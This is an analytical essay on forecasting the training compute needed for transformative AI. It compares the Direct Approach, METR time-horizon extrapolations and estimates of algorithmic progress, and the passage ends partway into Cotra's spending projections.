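An ideal judge reads a text one token at a time and knows exactly how likely the expert and the model are to write each token. Each token shifts the judge's odds, and the average shift in the natural logarithm of the odds equals the excess loss. The judge starts at even odds and reaches 90% confidence at odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 2.2. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. Dividing 1.76 by the excess loss gives the number of tokens the judge has to read.

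People are worse at this. The slowdown factor is the number of times more text a human judge needs than the ideal one. A slowdown of 50 is equivalent to noticing only one fiftieth of the evidence. The model's k-performance is the average number of tokens the human judge needs to tell it from an expert:

**k = 1.76 × slowdown / excess loss**

The same idea applies to other tasks. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves to recognise a chess program, the program would go undetected in nearly every game, because few games last that long. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.23. The ideal judge would recognise it after 8 tokens, and a person with a slowdown of 53 would need about 400 tokens, or 300 words.

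### One requirement, worked through

Epoch AI chose scientific writing as the task, reasoning that cheap automated research would probably be transformative. Its 80% range for k is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based loosely on the length of a scientific paper, which averages about 5,600 tokens. The slowdown has a median of 53.1, with a 15% chance of being below 9.84 and a 15% chance of being above 290. Both distributions came from an internal poll of Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its parameters, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's text.

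The middle of the range for k is about 21,000 tokens. The model therefore has to reach

excess loss = 1.76 × 53.1 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute is 6ND. The cheapest way to reach a given loss is to choose N and D so that α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. This splits the 0.0044 into about 0.00200 for parameters and 0.00243 for data:

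N = (306 / 0.00200)^(1/0.34) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ parameters

D = (411 / 0.00243)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸ tokens

6ND ≈ **5 × 10³⁴ FLOP**

The training data would come to more than 400 million words for every person now alive, far more than the internet contains. The formula estimates only the computation required, assuming that enough text is available.

This is very close to the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, but not much should be read into that. Epoch AI's figure assumes the algorithms of 2023, three years later than Cotra's. More importantly, the result is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Because the exponents are small, halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much compute, and cutting it tenfold takes 6.5 OOM more. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

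| Assumption changed | Requirement |
|---|---|
| None (k = 21,000, slowdown = 53.1) | 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| k = 2,000 tokens | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| k = 5,600 tokens, one average paper | 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| k = 222,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Slowdown = 290 | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Slowdown = 9.84 | 3 × 10³⁹ FLOP |
| α and β both lower by 0.05 | 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP |

The last row lowers each exponent by one standard deviation in Epoch AI's model. This probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because refitting the curve with lower exponents would also change A and B.

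If k and the slowdown are independent, those two inputs alone give an 80% range about 18 OOM wide. Barnett and Besiroglu criticized Cotra's estimates for spanning more than 20 OOM, but their method is hardly more precise. Their argument that experiments could narrow the range is stronger. They propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for deciding quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with the ideal judge would give the slowdown, and repeating the test on different kinds of text would show whether it is constant, as the method assumes. Researchers could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the results with the compute it actually took to master those games.

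### Why the result is a soft upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is competent if its work can't be distinguished from an expert's. If the work were worse, a good enough judge could use the flaws to identify the model. But a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. A Go program, for example, can play superbly in a style no human would use. Developers may therefore find a way to build transformative AI that needs less compute than imitating people this closely, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute required.

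The bound is uncertain partly because the scaling law has to hold for another 11 OOM beyond Chinchilla, and because Hoffmann's team fitted it to internet text, not scientific papers. I think the slowdown weakens the bound further. The assumption is most convincing for an ideal judge, but Epoch AI only requires the model to fool someone who misses about 98% of the evidence. An ideal judge would still identify the same model within 400 tokens. Fooling an ideal judge, which corresponds to a slowdown of 1, would require about 10⁴⁶ FLOP. So 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP is an upper bound only if the evidence people miss has little to do with competence. That seems plausible for odd word choices but much less plausible for a subtle mistake in a proof. A reader also cannot tell from a paper alone whether anybody ran the experiments it describes.

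Epoch AI makes two corrections to the distribution before using it to forecast dates. It first reduces the probability of low requirements, because developers had already trained models with about 10²⁵ FLOP and none was transformative. It then multiplies the distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in OOM, by 5/7 to turn an upper bound into something closer to a central estimate. In the worked example, this lowers the requirement from 9.7 to 6.9 OOM above 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI justifies the downward correction by saying that the bound is probably no more than a few OOM too high, but the choice of 5/7 is a judgement.

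Another option is to predict test scores from compute, without a judge. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple power law relates training budget to accuracy on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. The forecaster still has to decide what score on what test would amount to transformative AI, and ordinary benchmarks can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score.

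### Measuring AI systems by the length of their tasks

METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, because there can always be a longer task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest took up to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and then gave the tasks to AI systems. For each system they fitted a curve

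probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a task takes people, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The system therefore succeeds half the time when t = h, and h is its 50% time horizon. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across the whole period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

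The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the system usually finishes much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

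The human times come from people who had never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI systems' results matched the contractors' times better. Horizons are four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. They also vary by field. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software.

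### From a time horizon to a compute requirement

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses these measurements to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. This means the project could dismiss its human coders, spend 5% of its compute on running the AI, and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The modellers first relate the horizons of past systems to their effective compute. They then guess what horizon an automated coder would need and extrapolate to the effective compute at that horizon. The result is how much more effective compute is needed than current systems have, so it doesn't depend on any estimate about the brain.

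Forecasting time horizons from compute is safer than extrapolating them by date, because the trend may depend on continued growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. Under OpenAI's compute projections, the paper's model has AI reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation does.

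The requirement depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less additional compute than the one before. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, roughly what METR's ratio implies for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and the next doubling takes 0.5 OOM of effective compute, a round number I chose for illustration. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Model, wonders whether an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. Counting a month as 167 working hours, those horizons are 7.4 and 17.6 doublings above one hour.

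| OOM needed for each doubling | One-month horizon | 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer than for the last | 2.7 OOM | 4.2 OOM |
| The same as for the last | 3.7 OOM | 8.8 OOM |
| 10% more than for the last | 5.1 OOM | 22 OOM |

If each doubling of the time horizon is 10% easier than the last, the total can never exceed 5 OOM, so it hardly matters whether an automated coder needs a horizon of a month or a century. If each doubling is harder than the last, the required horizon matters more than anything else in the calculation. According to METR's January note, changing only how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the first automated coder in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2050.

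The argument for easier doublings is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must eventually bend upwards. This seems right, but it doesn't establish when the bend comes or how sharp it is. In METR's data from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which does reach infinity.

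Time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with threefold before, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 figures. This could be the start of the upward bend expected if doublings get easier, but Kokotajlo leans towards another explanation, which is that companies began rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. Scores on other benchmarks also sped up, though there is no theoretical reason to expect those to go to infinity. With his settings, the model predicts an automated coder in 2029 if doublings get easier and in 2034 if they don't. Using the recent doubling time of about four months moves the 2034 date to 2030, so in his version the current speed of the trend matters almost as much as its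 shape.

### What the latest measurements can settle

Newer systems should show whether the curve is bending, but the tests are no longer hard enough to measure them reliably. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects, partly because the model made poor choices on a more open-ended task. In November, METR (2026) thought the stronger Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development (R&D), though it was uncertain about this.

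Longer tests only partly solve the problem. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve working with other people. A "three-year horizon" could mean doing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or with none, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two. An extrapolation to one month is therefore shaky, and I doubt that a 100-year horizon has a definite meaning.

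*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, was published in November and includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were worse at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This matters for the choice of milestone because an AI could replace a project's programmers long before it could decide what they should work on.

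If enough data existed, Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI. *METR's Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is an early attempt to collect such data. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. One pilot on one task can't establish a trend, but repeating the study with each new generation of models could.

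*METR's A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can automate instead of time horizons. Kwa assumes that this share follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. He puts it at 25% to 50% in January 2026, and assumes that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Solving his equation for 99% gives a requirement of 3 to 10 OOM more effective compute than in January 2026, or about 6 OOM with middle values. At his starting growth rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, which would cover 6 OOM in between five and six years, close to his median date of 2032. He calls the inputs "basically educated guesses", but companies could measure them internally.

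### What each estimate predicts and what could refute it

| | Main assumption | Milestone | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's anchors | Brains or evolution indicate how much compute training needs | A model with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | A model with far more compute than an anchor requires that is not transformative |
| Direct Approach | A model that experts can't tell from a scientist is as capable as one | Automated scientific writing, treated as transformative | A model that passes the test but can't do research |
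| AI Futures Model | Time horizons keep rising with effective compute, and a long enough one is sufficient | Automated coder | A model that reaches the chosen horizon but can't replace the coders |
| Kwa's model | Automation follows an S-curve in effective compute | 99% of AI R&D tasks automated | Repeated uplift studies that show a different curve |

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound, so transformative AI that took much less than 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP would not refute it, but would show that the bound was of little use for predicting the date. The AI Futures Model is easier to refute, because each new system's measured time horizon can be above or below the one it predicts. But METR can only check the part of the curve its tasks cover, and the step from a long horizon to an automated coder will remain a guess until a company tries to work without programmers. For the next few years, I would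 give more weight to the measured trends than to estimates based on the brain. I would give much less weight to either kind of estimate for anything 10 orders of magnitude away.

When comparing forecasts, the milestones matter at least as much as the methods. An automated coder replaces programmers at AI companies. It need not be good at choosing experiments, which the AI Futures Model treats as a separate skill, or be able to run a laboratory or a factory. In his overall view, after adjusting the model's output, Kokotajlo put the automated coder at 2030 and an AI that can replace all human AI researchers at 2031. Even the later date is for a milestone inside AI companies. Cotra's 2050 date is for transformative AI, a different milestone, so the gap of about two decades doesn't show that the forecast has moved by that much.

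This effect can be large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second milestone also requires companies to deploy the machines, but 69 years seems too long for deployment alone, and the survey's wording probably explains part of the gap. To get from an automated coder to Cotra's milestone, a forecaster has to add the time AI takes to learn the rest of the work that matters. That time depends on how much the automated coder speeds up further research.

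## Projecting how better algorithms lower the requirement

Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, and the Direct Approach's requirement assumes 2023 algorithms. The crossing formula lowers each requirement by *a* OOM per year from then on as algorithms improve. Recent estimates of *a* range from about 0.2 to 1.8. If available compute grows by 0.5 OOM per year, an 8 OOM gap takes about 11 years to close at the lowest estimate and about 3.5 years at the highest.

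### Holding performance fixed

A higher test score can come from better algorithms or from more compute. Researchers can separate the two by holding the score fixed and finding the least compute that reached it in each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks from public code until each matched that figure, and counted the operations the training took.

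Six networks held the efficiency record in turn, starting with AlexNet. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less training compute than AlexNet, and by 2019 EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less. EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes over the images, and each pass took half the arithmetic. A 44-fold saving over seven years means the compute needed halved about every 16 months, or fell by 0.23 OOM a year.

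The result depends somewhat on how long the original developers kept training. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold, which is still 0.21 OOM a year. The choice of task matters much more. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in three years, or 0.6 OOM a year. They found even faster gains in Go and Dota 2, but those covered a year or less and came mostly from one research group's work.

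This method measures gains only after some system has reached the target. It leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up the methods of 2011, and Hernandez and Brown thought such first-time gains could be 100-fold or more. A forecaster of transformative AI wants to know how fast the compute requirement falls before anybody reaches the target, but nearly all the available measurements cover the period afterwards.

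### Cotra's halving times and limits

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time and two older comparisons. Commercial programs for a class of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, on fixed hardware. (The head of a company that sold such programs designed that benchmark and did the analysis.) A 2013 survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to Christiano, who knew its results. She then assumed slower progress than most of this evidence implied, and limited how far each anchor's requirement could fall:

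| Anchor | Halving time | OOM a year | Limit on the total fall | Years to reach the limit at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 0.09 | 2 OOM | 23 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 0.10 | 2 OOM | 20 |
| Genome | 3 years | 0.10 | 3 OOM | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 0.15 | 3 OOM | 20 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 0.15 | 4 OOM | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 0.15 | 5 OOM | 33 |

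Her projection for the short horizon falls from 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2100, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. In general, she allowed for more improvement in anchors that required more compute, which is reasonable if wasteful methods have more waste to remove.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reproduces Cotra's reasons for assuming a slower rate of algorithmic progress. Image recognition and optimisation are narrow problems with clear scores that large groups of researchers could work directly on improving. Researchers couldn't do that for a transformative model because none existed to test, so its compute requirement would fall only as a side effect of work on other systems. Halving the requirement might also take separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra added that she had spent less time on this input than on any of her other three main inputs, and that she expected many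 readers to change it.

Her first reason has weakened since 2020, because AI companies now work directly on the general-purpose models they hope will become transformative. Alexander also points to later research that measured about ten times faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. The slow rate she projected was a large part of why her date was so late.

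### Estimates for language models

Epoch AI's figure of about threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which parameters and training tokens both become more valuable over time:

N_eff = N·e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(d(Y − Y₀))

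Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is the base year, and *n* and *d* are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate *n* + *d*. For example, if a parameter and a token each double in value every 16 months, a FLOP doubles in value every 8 months. This is close to the estimated halving time for the compute needed to reach a given performance, which is about 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to 0.45 OOM a year.

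Later models in the data also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms and more compute. The method assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate badly, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, accepts in a 2026 article for Epoch AI that this may be a devastating objection. With updated data, he now gives a 95% interval for the growth rate of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, or 0.2 to 1.8 OOM.

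The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute, a gain of 1 OOM. Part of that gain would be a one-off, and the models cost much more to run.

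Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to cover more recent progress. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, and assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k·ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which is 0.78 orders of magnitude (OOM).

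This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from just twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The required compute falls fourfold each year if k is estimated from Llama 2 alone, and twentyfold if it is estimated from Llama 3.1 alone. If extra compute adds little capability, it would take an enormous amount of compute to match any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

### Catching up with an existing model

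The highest estimate is in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the minimum compute was falling.

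The median line fell by 1.21 OOM a year, or 16-fold. An average with weights he chose by judgement fell by 1.76 OOM a year, or 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The individual lines vary widely. The compute needed for an index score of 45 fell 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed for a score of 50 only halved, though that line had just two models. Leaving out the line for 45 lowers the weighted average to 1.39 OOM a year, or about 25-fold, so the median is a safer figure.

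One critic objected that the result depended largely on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score is inefficient, the next model to reach it will look like a great algorithmic advance. For instance, Grok 3 was the first to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, though algorithms had not improved that much in a week. But when Scher removed both Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell only to 1.64 OOM (44-fold), and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that objection but still thought the method too sensitive to arbitrary choices.

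Other biases are harder to remove. Newer models use more compute when answering, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Their developers may also have trained them specifically for the kinds of tests in the index. Most of the compute figures leave out post-training, which Scher thinks was a small share of the total for most of these models. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. When asked for a forecast, the critic expected the compute needed for a particular score to fall about 13-fold over the next year, so the two disagreed more about how to interpret the trend than about the trend itself.

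Scher's figures measure catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what another developer has already done. Companies that are catching up know the goal is achievable, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train their models on the leader's outputs. The first developer of a transformative model will have none of these advantages, so using a catch-up rate for *a* would probably make the forecast too early.

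### Gains from better data and distillation

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A project can't distil the first transformative model from a better one, since none will exist. Existing models can still help by writing and filtering training data, so a forecaster should discount these gains rather than exclude them.

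Better data could account for much of the rest. In *AI software progress*, Epoch AI counts improvements in data quality and training techniques as algorithmic progress. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* discusses an argument by Beren Millidge, who thinks that name is misleading for all the progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

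Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, directly measured how much compute better data and better training recipes save in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public training recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year (0.20 OOM), or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. The two kinds of improvement therefore seem to overlap, although Patel and Han found little interaction between them in the test scores.

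These runs used less than a millionth of the compute of the largest ones, and the results might not hold at the larger scale. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a lot, but a large model may learn more from a bigger and less carefully filtered data set. Most of the newer data sets were also selected from the same finite archive of the web.

Whether gains from data carry over to a transformative model depends on the kind of data. Clearer explanations of science should help a model that has to do research, but thousands of problems resembling a benchmark's questions may only improve its score on that benchmark. A forecaster who thinks most of the gain is limited to benchmarks should use a lower *a*, as Cotra did for a similar reason.

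### Prices, hardware and double counting

Prices provide another measure of progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running language models on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to October 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of this fall came from competition between sellers, so they repeated the analysis using only models that anyone can download and run, on which sellers can't charge much of a markup. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

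This is 0.48 OOM a year, almost the same as the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but it doesn't confirm that estimate, because it measures the cost of using a model and the crossing formula needs the cost of training one. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which lets a small model do what used to take a large one. The distinction between running costs and training costs is sound, though the essay's author claims no expertise in training LLMs.

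The same essay warns against counting hardware gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' maximum speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, but a forecast that assumes the new chips will run at 60% already includes it. The essay says such double counting probably explains part of a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year.

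As a check, the essay compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which reached the same performance seven years later for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or 0.40 OOM a year. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and, as a guess, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms, and 2.5 to better use of the chips. Only the better data and learning algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for training. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, or 0.23 OOM a year, which happens to match the rate for image recognition.

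### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 estimate for language models implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network that most language models use, and removed its improvements one by one. Most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, raised efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

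They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated that it would reach 352-fold at about 10²² FLOP, the typical training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, a better balance between parameters and data, which Hoffmann's team worked out in 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold (0.32 OOM) a year.

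The extrapolation covers about five OOM beyond the largest LSTM the team trained, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the total. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the difference between them. The team could not test data improvements or anything introduced after 2023.

Even so, the result shows that a historical rate can be used for *a* in the crossing formula only if it is measured from the same algorithms as the requirement. The 2.1-fold rate measures progress relative to an LSTM. Cotra's requirement assumed the algorithms of 2020, when developers already used Transformers, so a forecaster who starts from her figure can't count the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger models with the same modern design improves by 63% a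 year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, its advantage stays at twofold.

Scale-dependent gains also make *a* depend on *g*, the growth of available compute. Suppose *g* is 0.6 OOM a year, and *a* is 0.2 because larger runs add that much each year to the advantage of an existing algorithm. The gap closes by 0.8 OOM a year, so an 8 OOM gap takes ten years to close. If *g* halves, *a* halves too, and the gap takes twenty years to close. A forecaster who kept *a* at 0.2 would predict sixteen years.

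Scale probably doesn't fully explain such fast progress. In his article for Epoch AI, Ho observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation. He thinks scale and data both matter, but is not sure that either fully accounts for the pace. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Nevertheless, tenfold a year is his best guess once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

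### Choosing a rate and a limit

The last column of this table shows how long an 8 OOM gap would take to close if available compute grew by 0.5 OOM a year and nothing limited algorithmic progress.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute each year | *a* (OOM a year) | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative model, by judgement | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 0.09 to 0.15 | 12.3 to 13.6 |
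| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 0.20 | 11.4 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.23 | 11.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.32 | 9.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 0.45 | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 0.78 | 6.3 |
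| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.21 | 4.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 1.76 | 3.5 |

For the first transformative model, a range of about 0.2 to 1.0 seems defensible. The low end comes from small controlled experiments that left out post-training. The high end includes post-training, but also some distillation and tuning for benchmarks. The catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon other companies could copy a transformative model.

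A limit on total algorithmic progress can matter more than the rate. Suppose algorithms can lower the requirement by at most 3 OOM, as Cotra assumed for the medium horizon. Growth in compute has to cover the other 5 OOM of the gap, which takes ten years at 0.5 OOM a year. Any *a* above 0.3 then gives the same crossing date, because algorithms reach their limit before the crossing. With a limit of 5 OOM, the crossing takes at least six years, and raising *a* above about 0.83 doesn't bring it sooner.

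If the requirement has fallen tenfold a year since 2020, it has fallen by about 6 OOM, more than Cotra allowed for any anchor. At 0.45 OOM a year, it would have fallen by 2.7 OOM, close to her limit for the medium horizon. A forecaster who uses one of the newer rates therefore needs to reconsider her limits as well.

Some kinds of improvement have clear limits, since chips can't run at more than 100% of their maximum speed and developers can only filter a fixed stock of text so far. New architectures and new ways of producing data have no such obvious limit. The human brain suggests that there could be room for much more improvement than Cotra allowed. By her estimate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32, ten OOM less than the medium-horizon anchor requires. Evolution gave that brain a head start of unknown value, so a machine might not be able to learn with so little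 compute, but the comparison is still a reason to give the limit a wide range instead of fixing it at 3 OOM.

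## Projecting what one project will spend and what a dollar buys

The crossing formula also needs available compute, which is the price of the largest training run a project would pay for, multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys. Cotra projected the two factors separately. She put the most expensive run of 2025 at $1 billion and expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that year, which gives

10⁹ dollars × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

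In her model, spending on one training run doubles about every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. It then grows at the same rate as that economy, assumed to be 3% a year. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. All amounts are in 2020 dollars, so these rates exclude inflation.

### The doubling time in Cotra's best guess

Cotra projects that spending on a training run will rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, and concludes that it will double about every two years. A hundredfold rise is 6.6 doublings, so over 15 years each doubling takes 2.26 years. The template spreadsheet for her model uses 2 years, but it also gives all six anchors equal weight and the same rate of algorithmic progress, so its entries are placeholders. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting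 tournament, lists 2.5 years. Cotra reviewed that comparison and agreed that 2.5 years could stand for the whole period from 2025.

The best-guess calculation therefore uses 2.5 years, and "about two years" is a rounded summary of the argument behind it. Neither value gives exactly $100 billion in 2040. The table below applies each one until spending reaches the ceiling. The ceiling starts at $233 billion, which is 1% of US GDP in 2021 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*.

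| Year | Largest run, doubling every 2.5 years | Largest run, doubling every 2 years | FLOP per dollar | Available compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
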